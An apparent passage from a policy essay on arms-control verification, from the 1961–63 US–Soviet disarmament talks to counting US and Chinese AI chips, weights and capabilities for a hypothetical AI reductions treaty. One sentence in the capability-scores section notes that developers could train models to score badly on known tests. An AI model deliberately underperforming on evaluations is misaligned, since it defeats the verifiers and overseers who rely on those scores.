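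The 2018 paper also has a rule for the fastest sequence of reductions between two players. Each side first gives up the weapons that are worth most to it relative to the harm they do to the other. Weapons that are useful only as a threat go last, because each side can use them to punish the other for stopping early. Divide and choose, by contrast, would tend to remove these weapons first.

The umbrella that the Soviet Union proposed in 1963 follows the same logic as the rule for the fastest sequence, since each power would have kept some missiles until the end. But Deng and Conitzer assume in their model that both sides see every cut and that nobody can rearm, and they leave cases where either assumption fails to future work. A government that doubted either assumption would want a larger umbrella than the model suggests.

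## Matching inspection to each step and deciding when to move on

Each side needs to know what forces the other still has to judge whether a step keeps the balance. Inspectors can find this out, but the same information can help an attacker target those forces, so inspection can itself give one side an advantage.

In the earlier example, a 30 percent cut left Side A with 700 missiles and Side B with 350. If A knew where all 350 were, about 88 would survive an attack, fewer than the 100 B needed to deter A. If A can't locate 100 of them, it can aim its 700 missiles only at the other 250, of which about 38 would survive. B would then have 138 left, enough to deter A. If inspectors revealed where the hidden 100 were, B would again be left with about 88.

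Opening A's sites in the same way would hardly matter, so equal inspection would hurt only B. B's 350 missiles could destroy only about 175 of A's 700, wherever A kept the rest.

The Soviet Union was in roughly B's position in 1955, when President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies". The two countries would have exchanged blueprints of their military installations and allowed each other's aircraft to survey their territory. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *The politics of verification* finds that American leaders sincerely feared a surprise attack and wanted to reduce the danger. But the United States already had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces and mainly lacked their exact locations, which Open Skies would have revealed.

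Without inspection, the danger is that a state hides weapons, which become more valuable as it destroys the ones everybody knows about. Twenty hidden missiles add 2 percent to a force of 1,000 but 20 percent to a force of 100:

| Declared missiles | 20 hidden missiles add | 100 hidden missiles add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2 percent | 10 percent |
| 700 | 3 percent | 14 percent |
| 350 | 6 percent | 29 percent |
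| 100 | 20 percent | 100 percent |

If both sides declare that they have no missiles left, a side that has hidden 20 has a monopoly. Finkelstein (1962), in *Arms inspection*, concluded that fairly light inspection might be enough for the first stage of the American plan, since small violations would give a cheater little advantage until later.

### The sentence dropped in September 1961

A sentence in paragraph 6 of the American draft that McCloy's team tabled on 14 September 1961 would have required inspectors to verify that "retained armed forces and armaments do not exceed agreed levels at any stage". The sentence was probably a late addition, since it does not appear in the draft that the U.S. Department of State had sent to New York on 2 September, although a few words of that copy are illegible.

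Zorin refused only this sentence. McCloy and Dean thought they could drop it without giving up the American position, because the Soviet side agreed to leave the question for later without prejudice to either government. To put that position on record, they proposed to file at the UN a memorandum they had already given the Soviet delegation, send Zorin a letter from McCloy, restate the requirement in the new American disarmament programme, and have American speakers repeat it in the UN debate. The U.S. Department of State published the programme that month as *Freedom From War* (1961).

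McCloy sent his letter on 20 September, the day the two governments submitted the Agreed Principles. He called the inspection of retained forces "a key element in the United States position". Zorin replied the same day. SIPRI quotes him as saying that the Soviet Union favoured "the most thorough and strict international control" over disarmament measures, but was "resolutely opposed to the establishment of control over armaments".

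Zorin and Stevenson had signed a text that supports both positions. Paragraph 6 requires "firm assurance that all parties are honouring their obligations", and inspectors who only watch a state destroy 300 missiles cannot be sure that it has kept no more than 700. But the paragraph also ties the extent of control to "the disarmament measures being carried out in each stage", which a Soviet lawyer could take to mean only the destruction of weapons.

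According to the United Nations record, Zorin argued in November that inspecting retained forces "would give a unilateral advantage to States with aggressive intentions". His wording is close to that of the balance criterion. The Americans could have used the same criterion to argue for inspecting those forces, since a state that hid weapons would also gain an advantage.

Zorin also repeated Khrushchev's offer to accept whatever controls the West wanted if the West accepted the Soviet programme of general and complete disarmament. He had told McCloy much the same in June, according to the U.S. State Department. The offer was a real concession about the end of the process, when hidden weapons would be most valuable, but it did not help with the earlier years, when each side would give up weapons without knowing what the other had kept.

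### Which cuts require a look at what is left

At Geneva in April 1962, Arthur Dean argued that the nature of an obligation determines what kind of control it needs. Finkelstein thought this a useful standard and worked out what it implies:

| Obligation | What inspectors have to establish |
| --- | --- |
| Destroy 300 missiles | That the state destroyed 300 missiles |
| Destroy 30 percent of missiles | How many the state had at the start and how many remain |
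| Keep no more than 700 missiles | How many remain |
| Stop making missiles | What declared factories are doing, and that there are no secret ones |

The American outline used percentages for weapons and a ceiling for troops, so it could not work without some check on retained forces. A schedule that begins with fixed numbers, like Foster's exchange of 720 bombers, does not need that check at first.

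The Soviet draft had the same problem, because its first stage would have abolished all delivery vehicles, which amounts to a ceiling of zero. Inspectors can watch a state destroy every missile it has declared, but to confirm that it has none left, they would have to search the whole country.

### Opening a country zone by zone

The American outline included a possible compromise, an idea that Finkelstein associates with Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor. The amount of inspection would rise with the amount of disarmament. A memorandum published by the U.S. Department of State shows that someone had suggested this principle to McCloy as early as June 1961. The version that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency published in 1962 would have worked as follows:

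1. Each state divides its territory into an agreed number of zones.
2. At the start of each step, it declares the total weapons, troops and restricted activities in each zone, but not where in the zone they are.
3. Other parties choose which zones to open, following an agreed timetable. The inspected state and its allies have no say.
4. The inspected state then gives the exact location of everything it has declared in the chosen zones.
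5. Inspectors search those zones from the air and on the ground, with arrangements to stop the state from secretly moving weapons in or out.
6. Each zone stays open once inspectors have visited it. By the end of the third stage, they have covered the whole country.

This is a form of sampling, like testing a few items from each batch in a factory. A state that hides weapons doesn't know which zones the other side will pick, so it risks discovery wherever it puts them. An honest state can keep most of its missile sites secret during the early steps, when the other side still has enough missiles to attack them.

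At Geneva that April, the British delegate, Joseph Godber, suggested that the percentage of zones open to inspection should equal the percentage of armaments eliminated. States would open 10 percent of their zones when they had eliminated 10 percent of their armaments, and 20 percent when they had eliminated 20 percent. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, Godber argued that this met the Soviet principle that the percentage of inspection must not exceed the percentage of disarmament.

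Suppose a country has 20 zones, the other side picks at random, and inspectors find everything in the zones they open. The chance that they find at least some of the hidden weapons is then:

| Disarmament completed | Zones open | All hidden in one zone | Hidden in four zones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percent | 2 | 10 percent | 37 percent |
| 20 percent | 4 | 20 percent | 62 percent |
| 30 percent | 6 | 30 percent | 79 percent |
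| 65 percent | 13 | 65 percent | 99 percent |

A small stock hidden in one place would probably go undetected throughout the first stage. That is tolerable if the stock is only 20 missiles out of 1,000. A larger stock would be more dangerous, but it would also be harder to fit into a single zone and therefore more likely to be found.

Godber told the Soviet delegation that if it rejected the idea, it was obliged to suggest another. He also proposed that a subcommittee study the question. Zorin had said he would study other states' proposals carefully, but on 24 April he was still attacking the inspection of retained forces as a "legalized system of international espionage". The Soviet Union did not adopt the zonal scheme.

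A stronger objection than the general one about espionage was that 10 percent of a country's zones may contain much more than 10 percent of its secrets. Suppose B keeps 200 of its 500 missiles in two zones. B has to declare the total in each zone, so A knows which two. If A picks them for inspection in the first year, it learns the exact position of 40 percent of B's missiles in return for 10 percent disarmament. It would make more sense to start a search for hidden weapons in zones that B had declared empty.

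Choosing zones by lot would prevent this kind of targeting, since two zones in 20 would on average reveal a tenth of the missiles. But the other side could not then follow up a suspicion. Finkelstein noted that the outline left open whether the choice would be random, and expected governments to steer it towards the zones that interested them. The inspected state would also draw the zone boundaries, so it could try to protect its most sensitive sites.

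The scheme was also uneven because much information about American forces was public, while Soviet forces depended much more on secrecy. If each country had opened two zones, the Soviet Union would probably have given away more.

### The American argument over verification in 1963

By July 1963 American officials were unsure how much inspection they needed. At a meeting that month on the separable first stage, which would have made deep cuts in delivery vehicles, Rusk asked CIA director McCone how reliable American intelligence was.

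McCone replied that the CIA could not determine accurately enough how many weapons the Soviet Union had kept. According to the State Department's record, he said the agency knew nothing about whether Soviet launchers had spare missiles to reload with, and little about the factories. Its methods could stop working, or the Soviet Union could deceive it. He did not expect the agency to do as well as it had in Cuba, and he was uneasy even about what the United States knew there.

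He added that Soviet declarations were certain to differ from American estimates, and that the United States could resolve the differences only by revealing some of its intelligence methods. The Americans therefore also had reason to fear what verification would expose.

Rusk asked whether this applied even to large missiles, and McCone said it did. But McCone had no evidence that the Soviet Union was camouflaging them, and defectors had given no hint of it. He cited only Khrushchev's 1959 boast that he could hide missiles in canyons.

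Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, agreed with McCone about very deep cuts, but he thought inspectors could check a 30 percent cut, and possibly a 50 percent one, by watching only the factories and the destruction of weapons. Intelligence had improved, and officials no longer thought that a 15 percent difference in the number of missiles mattered much. Wiesner also preferred to negotiate in fixed numbers instead of percentages, because the totals were uncertain.

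The example of hidden missiles supports Wiesner about the first stage. Hiding 100 missiles would add only 14 percent to a declared force of 700. After a 50 percent cut from 1,000 to 500, it would add 20 percent, which exceeds his limit. His "possibly" was about right, at least if 100 is a reasonable guess at how many missiles a state could hide.

Factories are also hard to monitor. In *Letter from McCone to Foster, April 6*, McCone warned that a state could keep its factories idle but intact, store finished components, and train workers from time to time, then return to full production very quickly. Inspectors who saw no missiles leaving the factory could easily miss these preparations.

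Foster said McCone's lack of confidence puzzled him. He asked why the United States could rely on intelligence when it built up its forces but not when it reduced them. McNamara replied that it used a safety factor of 100 percent when building forces.

A government that overestimates its rival while building ends up with more missiles than it needs, but one that underestimates its rival while disarming may end up with too few. It can guard against this by keeping a surplus during the reductions. If it thinks it needs 200 missiles, it can stop at 400 until inspectors have better access. Wiesner's proposal would then be reasonable for the first cuts, and McCone's demand for a reliable count would apply before the later ones.

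### The trade-off between transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a general theory of why rivals seldom limit their weapons together, even though doing so could often save them money. They argue that an agreement needs enough monitoring to expose cheating, but monitoring also reveals things that a rival could use in a war. If one side needs more monitoring to be reassured than the other can safely allow, they cannot make a deal.

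In the example of B's 100 concealed missiles, B still has the 100 survivors it needs as long as at least 25 stay concealed. B can therefore safely let inspectors see up to 325 of its 350 missiles. An agreement is possible if A would be satisfied with seeing 300, but not if A insists on seeing all 350.

Coe and Vaynman's evidence comes from Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. They calculate that these three arms competitions account for almost 40 percent of all arming worldwide over the past two centuries.

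Iraq secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991, then obstructed the UN inspectors who could have confirmed that they were gone. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear that inspections would make him easier to attack. The fear had a basis, since American intelligence did use the UN inspections to eavesdrop on his security services.

The theory also fits the timing of the Cold War treaties. Finkelstein predicted in 1962 that satellites would make secrecy less valuable, particularly for fixed installations. By the time the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection in the INF and START treaties, satellites had found most of the missile silos, so inspectors would have added little to an American target list.

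But governments sometimes demanded inspection because they did not want a treaty. SIPRI cites Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in the SALT talks, who said President Nixon had told the delegation to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet side proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known that Moscow would almost certainly refuse. William Colby, a former CIA director, doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would want Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops.

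The Soviet Union sometimes proposed intrusive monitoring too. In a historical survey that SIPRI cites, 20 of 22 American verification proposals included some form of it, as did six of nine Soviet ones. SIPRI warns that both governments made some of these offers expecting a refusal. A dispute over inspection is therefore weak evidence that inspection was the real obstacle, though Coe and Vaynman are probably right that the trade-off prevented many agreements.

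Vaynman later extended the theory. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), she argued that new technology for checking treaties can also make inspections more useful for espionage. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), she and Tristan Volpe argued that the trade-off is worst for technologies that are widely used in both the armed forces and the civilian economy and whose military uses are hard to recognise. Inspectors then have to examine a great deal, most of it unrelated to the treaty.

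### Who decides when to begin the next stage

Paragraph 4 of the Agreed Principles requires a decision before each new stage but does not specify who makes it. Under the American outline of April 1962, the second stage could begin only after the first-stage measures were complete, preparations for the second stage were ready, and all militarily significant states had joined the treaty.

A Control Council, with the major powers as permanent members and other states taking turns, would review these conditions during the last three months of the first stage. If a permanent member declared that the parties had not met them, it could have the stage extended by up to three months. If it still objected after that, the UN Security Council would decide. Britain, France and China, as well as the two superpowers, could presumably have vetoed that decision.

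The United States amended this procedure on 8 August 1962, and Stevenson later circulated the amendment to the UN. The Control Council itself would decide whether to move to the next stage, by a two-thirds majority that included both the United States and the Soviet Union. A permanent member that objected could still get an extension of up to three months, after which the council would vote again.

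The amendment removed the Security Council from the process and left only two countries with an explicit veto. It had no provision for what would happen if the second vote failed too. Presumably the parties would have stayed at their first-stage levels, with no deadline for going further.

A veto lets a state halt disarmament at the point that suits it best. How much this matters depends on the schedule:

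| Where the process stops | Side A has | Side B has | Who gains by stopping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After a 30 percent cut in everything | 700 missiles, 35 divisions | 350 missiles, 70 divisions | Neither, by the ratio test |
| After abolishing missiles, before cutting divisions | 50 divisions | 100 divisions | B |
| After the first of three steps towards equal ceilings | 783 missiles, 45 divisions | 450 missiles, 78 divisions | Neither clearly, since each side leads by 1.74 to 1 in one category |

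In the second row, B could keep objecting to the preparations for the next stage, and A would have no missiles to pressure B with. The schedule is more to blame for this than the veto. If a schedule meets the balance criterion at the end of every stage, neither side gains a military advantage by stopping there.

Automatic transition has the opposite problem. If B secretly makes no cuts and the timetable continues into the second stage, A drops to 350 missiles and 17 or 18 divisions while B keeps 500 missiles and 100 divisions.

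Finkelstein pointed out that a government convinced by its own evidence of a serious violation will act to protect itself, whether or not the inspectors have proved anything. A would therefore refuse to continue once it was convinced that B was cheating, whatever the treaty said. The treaty's rule for moving to the next stage matters more when the evidence is ambiguous. If the transition is automatic, a government that has doubts must either keep disarming or break the treaty. A veto allows it to wait legally, but also allows a government to stall by pretending to have doubts.

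One way to tell honest doubts from pretended ones is to separate fact-finding from decision-making. In the talks on banning nuclear tests, Burma's delegate, James Barrington, observed that monitoring instruments only record data, which experts may interpret differently. He wanted an impartial scientific body to settle such disputes. A similar body could report whether each side had met its obligations, leaving governments to decide what to do. The August amendment required the Control Council to vote "in the light of specified criteria" but did not state what the criteria were.

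The condition about other states also gave countries outside the treaty a veto, which the amendment left in place. China could have prevented the second stage for everyone else by refusing to join.

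## Taking stock of unlike AI assets

China was an outsider in the disarmament talks of the 1960s, but it and the United States are the two main rivals in artificial intelligence. Anyone drafting AI reductions for them under the balance criterion must first list what each side has, as with missiles and divisions. This list is harder to draw up because several of the most valuable items are information, which a government can hand over while keeping a copy.

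### What a state or bloc can hold

A developer trains an AI model by running large amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips, often for months. The result is a file of learned numbers called the model weights. Running the finished model also takes chips, and heavier use takes more. Compute is the processing power used for both training and running models.

The replacement times below are rough estimates.

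| Asset | Can outsiders count it? | Can its owner get rid of it? | Can others copy it? | Time to replace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips | Mostly | Yes | No | Months, while the factories run |
| Chip factories | Yes | Yes | Only with great difficulty | Several years |
| Power supply for data centres | Yes, at large sites | Yes, or divert it to other uses | No | One to several years |
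| Model weights | No | Only by deleting every copy | Yes, within hours | Months to retrain, minutes from a hidden copy |
| Training methods | No | No, because people remember them | Yes, in a conversation | None needed |
| Training data | Barely | Only by deleting every copy | Yes, within days | Days to years |
| Skilled people | Roughly | No | No, but they can move and teach | Years |
| Models in military or industrial use | Robots yes, software barely | Yes | The software, yes | Hours for software, longer for machines |

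Of the assets used to build AI, chips are the most like weapons that can be counted. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Factories are even easier to count. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory placed beside them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a factory for advanced AI chips in secret today.

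Destroying chips achieves little while those factories run. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, if every owner destroyed 30 percent of its chips, the share of arms to be cut in the first stage of the American plan of 1962, new production would replace them in under three months. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that growth in sales has slowed since 2024 to about 2.5-fold a year. If the stock grew at that pace, replacement would take about three and a half months.

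Weights are at the other extreme, since a model with a trillion of them fits on a portable drive and a thief who copies the file leaves the owner's version untouched. A rival can also get much of the benefit through distillation, training its own model on the answers of a better one. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a study for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead in AI "functionally illusory" if China could take most of it overnight in these ways. He adds that the leading American developers are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign intelligence service.

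Better training methods can also take the place of new chips. If they halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a side that destroyed half its chips over a year could still train the same models afterwards. Methods seldom improve that much for missiles, and the improvements can't be downloaded.

Stocktaking is also difficult because the same chip can serve civil and military purposes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes partnerships between defence contractors and the leading AI companies, and command systems that assign tasks to drones and propose targets for soldiers. These command systems can run on the same hardware that businesses use to answer customers' emails. Epoch AI notes that the leading AI developers use only part of the world's AI compute. A deep cut in compute would therefore fall mostly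 on other businesses.

Fujimoto and Benz also cite three differences between AI and nuclear weapons identified by the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison. AI is digital, it may change a great deal while diplomats are still negotiating, and private companies lead its development. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In 1962 the American government could offer up its own bombers, but in an AI agreement it would be promising to destroy property that belongs to private companies.

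### The United States and China in late 2026

Epoch measures different kinds of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated performance. Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, began shipping the H100 in 2022.

| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of world AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72 percent | About 10 percent |
| Leading designer's output in 2026, chips | 5.9 million (Nvidia) | 1.5 million (Huawei) |
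| The same output in H100-equivalents | 23 million | 880,000 |
| A major data centre, H100-equivalents | About 1.2 million (Colossus 2) | 81,000 (Horinger) |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 |
| Best score on the Arena leaderboard, March 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 |

The shares in the first row come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and China's includes the chips it makes itself. The American share is still rising and reached 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10 percent by performance, so its average chip is much weaker than the world average.

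The gap is wider in chip production. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia sells, and Epoch AI estimates that they add up to less than 4 percent of Nvidia's compute. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Huawei has gotten some of its supply from foreign stockpiles and smugglers. If it used only Chinese memory, its output might stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028.

But "American" production is only partly American, since Nvidia designs its chips in California and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The 1961 phrase "group of States" would therefore be important. If the inventory counted Taiwanese, South Korean and Dutch factories on the American side, China could demand limits on them, and three governments outside the talks would have to agree. A war that cut Taiwan off would hurt both sides, although Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to such shocks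 as the United States.

American and Chinese models are much closer. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), puts the American lead at six to nine months, and Parrack puts it at a few months. Wang notes that American companies attract many Chinese researchers with higher pay and more compute. China still has what JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes as a deep bench of AI engineers, along with cheaper models. The count of notable models is from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. China may even be ahead in industrial use, as it installs more industrial robots than any other country, according to BestHub's summary of the Stanford report.

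China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so it could power far more chips than it can get. Its AI chips draw only about 11 percent of the power used by AI chips worldwide, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*.

The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing as lower bounds because much of it is hidden. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The same estimates imply that China had bought legally or made another 1.2 million or so, for a total between about 1.5 million and 2.8 million. If the median corresponds to an American lead of about 7 to 1, the actual lead could be between 5 to 1 and 9 to 1.

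Trade records give some idea of how such gaps arise. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Parrack's lead of 9 to 1 and Wang's of about 7 to 1 are both within the range. In Vienna, the two alliances spent over a decade disputing a much smaller discrepancy in troop numbers.

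The two sides would also replace destroyed chips at different speeds. If China had about 2 million H100-equivalents and destroyed 30 percent, it would need about eight months of Huawei's 2026 output to replace them, and more than two years if that output fell to 1 percent of Nvidia's. American owners could probably replace 30 percent of theirs in about three months. Equal percentage cuts would therefore favour the United States unless both sides stopped adding new chips, much as a 30 percent cut in tanks would have favoured the side with more in storage.

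### Export rules and rented chips

American export rules are one reason for the imbalance, and they can change it faster than most treaties could. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them, revised its licensing policy for advanced chips in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains that an exporter of Nvidia's H200 has to show that sales to China will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers.

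The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so the sale would more than double China's stock. Other things being equal, a 7 to 1 lead would shrink to about 3 to 1. A drafter would need to set the starting date and freeze both sides' purchases from that date, or a single licensing decision could outweigh a whole stage of reductions.

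Until November 2026 a Chinese company could also use American chips that it could not legally buy, by renting them in, say, a Malaysian data centre. This was legal because BIS had decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The new rule took effect on 19 November. Its purpose, according to BIS (2026), is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means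 more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. Centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence, and most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need one too.

An inventory needs a similar rule for assigning chips to countries. Suppose an American company owns 100,000 chips in Singapore and rents them to a Chinese developer. The chips belong to Singapore by location, to the United States by ownership and to China by use. Epoch bases its national shares mainly on customs records, which show where chips went but not who rents them. The 10 percent for China therefore understates what Chinese companies could use before November. Counting by use seems closest to the purpose of the balance criterion, but a user can cancel a contract the day before an inspection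 and sign a new one the day after.

The November rule also removed earlier export controls on model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had imposed them on certain advanced closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. The United States now has detailed rules on where chips may go but no separate export category for model weights.

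### Rated chip performance as a scale

H100-equivalents are the modern counterpart of the naval yardstick, with one standard chip in place of one standard cruiser. Epoch derives them from total processing performance, or TPP, the unit in the November rule:

TPP = trillions of operations a second × number of bits in each number the chip works on

If a chip can work on numbers of several lengths, its TPP is the highest result. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Huawei's Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion, which gives it a TPP of about 8,000, or about half an H100-equivalent.

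ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses a simpler version, dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. The two versions give different results for some newer chips. Nvidia's B300 is unusually fast on 4-bit numbers, so it counts as 3.4 H100s by TPP but only about 2.3 by 8-bit speed. The Ascend 950 counts as half an H100 either way. A Chinese negotiator would therefore prefer the 8-bit version, which makes a B300 worth four or five Ascend 950s instead of nearly seven.

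Other reasonable measures differ even more. The table compares the B300 with the 950DT, the version of the Ascend with more memory bandwidth. It assumes a price of $40,000 for the B300 and $20,000 for the 950DT.

| Measure | Nvidia B300 | Huawei 950DT | Nvidia's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4-bit speed, thousand trillion operations a second | 13.5 | 2 | 6.75 to 1 |
| 8-bit speed, the same unit | About 4.5 | 1 | About 4.5 to 1 |
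| 4-bit speed per dollar, billion operations a second | 340 | 100 | 3.4 to 1 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 8 | 4 | 2 to 1 |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar, gigabytes a second | 0.2 | 0.2 | None |

Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can move data in and out of its memory. It often limits how quickly a trained model can produce text, so a comparison that leaves it out overstates the United States' lead in that kind of work. The overstatement is smaller for Huawei as a whole, since about half of its 2026 output is a cheaper version with a bandwidth of only 1.6 terabytes a second.

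Leaving out software also makes H100-equivalents overstate China's computing power. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips spend more time waiting for data. Epoch thinks the real gap is probably wider than the rated one.

In *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*, Liao objects to comparing single chips, arguing that China can make up for weak chips by linking many of them with fast optical networks and large pools of shared memory. Huawei already joins 384 chips into one system, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. His point is fair for training, where thousands of chips have to work together. But linking chips does not produce more of them, and a country with a twenty-fifth of its rival's output has to divert the chips for each large system from other uses.

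In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while rated compute grew 2.6-fold, according to its *AI chips*. A treaty that counted only rated compute would have missed much of the increase.

Official figures may count different kinds of operation. According to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a Chinese government programme aimed for 300 exaflops (300 million trillion operations a second) of national computing capacity in 2025, measured on 32-bit numbers. That equals about 4.5 million H100s at their ordinary 32-bit speed, but only about 600,000 in the closest format that the H100's AI circuits can handle. An inspector who received that figure in a declaration would have to ask which kind of operation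 it counted before using it.

### Power and training computation

Power is probably the easiest scale to check from outside, because a data centre needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see, but it doesn't measure how much computing the chips do with the electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, or 480 per megawatt. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1,000 H100s per megawatt. Horinger would therefore count as about twice as large by power as by performance, and an equal ceiling in megawatts would favour the side with more efficient chips.

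For China as a whole the gap is still small, with a share of about 11 percent by power and 10 percent by performance. Nvidia chips make up a large part of China's stock, which would explain the small gap, though the two figures come from different databases and are not strictly comparable. The gap should widen as Huawei's share grows. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 351 megawatts in early 2028 with only 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 400 per megawatt.

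Training computation measures a model by the total number of operations that went into making it. Analysts usually estimate it as

operations ≈ 6 × weights in use × pieces of text processed

where a piece of text is a word or part of one. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion pieces of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If the developer doesn't publish these numbers, analysts can multiply the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of the time the chips were busy.

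In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up such estimates for a database of notable models and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the computation. He cautions that the result covers only the models in the database, not everything a country can do.

The measure also leaves out better methods and what a developer learned from someone else's model. If an American company uses 10²⁶ operations to train a model and a Chinese company distils most of its ability into another model with a tenth as many, the measure shows a 10 to 1 American lead when there may be hardly any. This makes the United States look stronger, while secret training runs could distort the total in either direction.

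### Capability scores

Benchmark scores avoid the hardware altogether and measure what the models can do. The best-known combined scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives every model an ability and every test a difficulty, and finds the values that best fit all the published results:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

The parameter s measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. Analysts can use the method to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. They can also convert a lead in points into time. If the best score rises by 14 points a year, a lead of 7 points equals six months.

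On Arena, people see two models' answers to the same question and pick the better one, and these choices determine each model's chess-style rating. The Next Web (2026), which reported the Arena scores for March, describes the American lead of 39 points as less than three percentage points. That figure seems to come from dividing 39 by the score of about 1,500. The percentage is meaningless because the zero on such a scale is arbitrary, and adding 1,000 to every score would shrink the percentage without changing who wins. On the usual formula, a lead of 39 points means the higher-rated model wins about 56 percent of the time.

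All such scores measure one copy of a model. If the United States and China had equally good models but the United States could run nine times as many copies, the index would rate them as equal. This omission favours China, though it would matter little for a task that needs only a few copies, such as designing a weapon.

Public scores also cover only the models that outsiders can test. OpenAI scrapped the release of a finished model in September 2026 after the model failed internal safety tests, so at least one company had a model that was missing from every public ranking. American developers are ahead and probably hold back more, which would make their lead look smaller in public scores than it is. But outsiders don't know what Chinese developers or either country's armed forces have.

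A treaty would make the scores less reliable. Developers now want high scores because customers read them. If a score decided which models a country had to give up, developers would want low scores, and they can easily train a model to do badly on a known test.

### The argument over compute as the main unit

Parrack makes the most detailed case for compute as the measure of national strength. He estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese one, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast. The gain in speed is smaller because research output does not grow in proportion to the number of experiments and researchers. If these figures are right, research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute.

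Parrack expects a compute advantage to count in full when it comes to using AI, because nine times the compute runs nine times as many AI workers, in the economy or, if necessary, in the armed forces. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, likewise argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power.

In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) favour compute for a different reason. They think states could oversee large-scale use of AI chips and work out from it which models, data and code a developer had used. This does not require compute to be a good measure of strength.

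The case against measuring AI assets by chips starts from the results. The Next Web notes that the United States spends 23 times as much private money on AI as China for a very small lead in model performance. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that Chinese developers are pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of the limits on their industry. A scale based on chips measures the wrong thing if what matters is the use of cheap models in factories.

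Koopmanschap and Barten worry more about whether the unit will stay useful than about how accurate it is now. As the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls, more actors can reach it, and the data centres that inspectors have to find get smaller. They think inspectors could still track new chips and monitor known sites, but that finding hidden sites would become unmanageable. A ceiling on compute would also have to keep falling to have the same effect.

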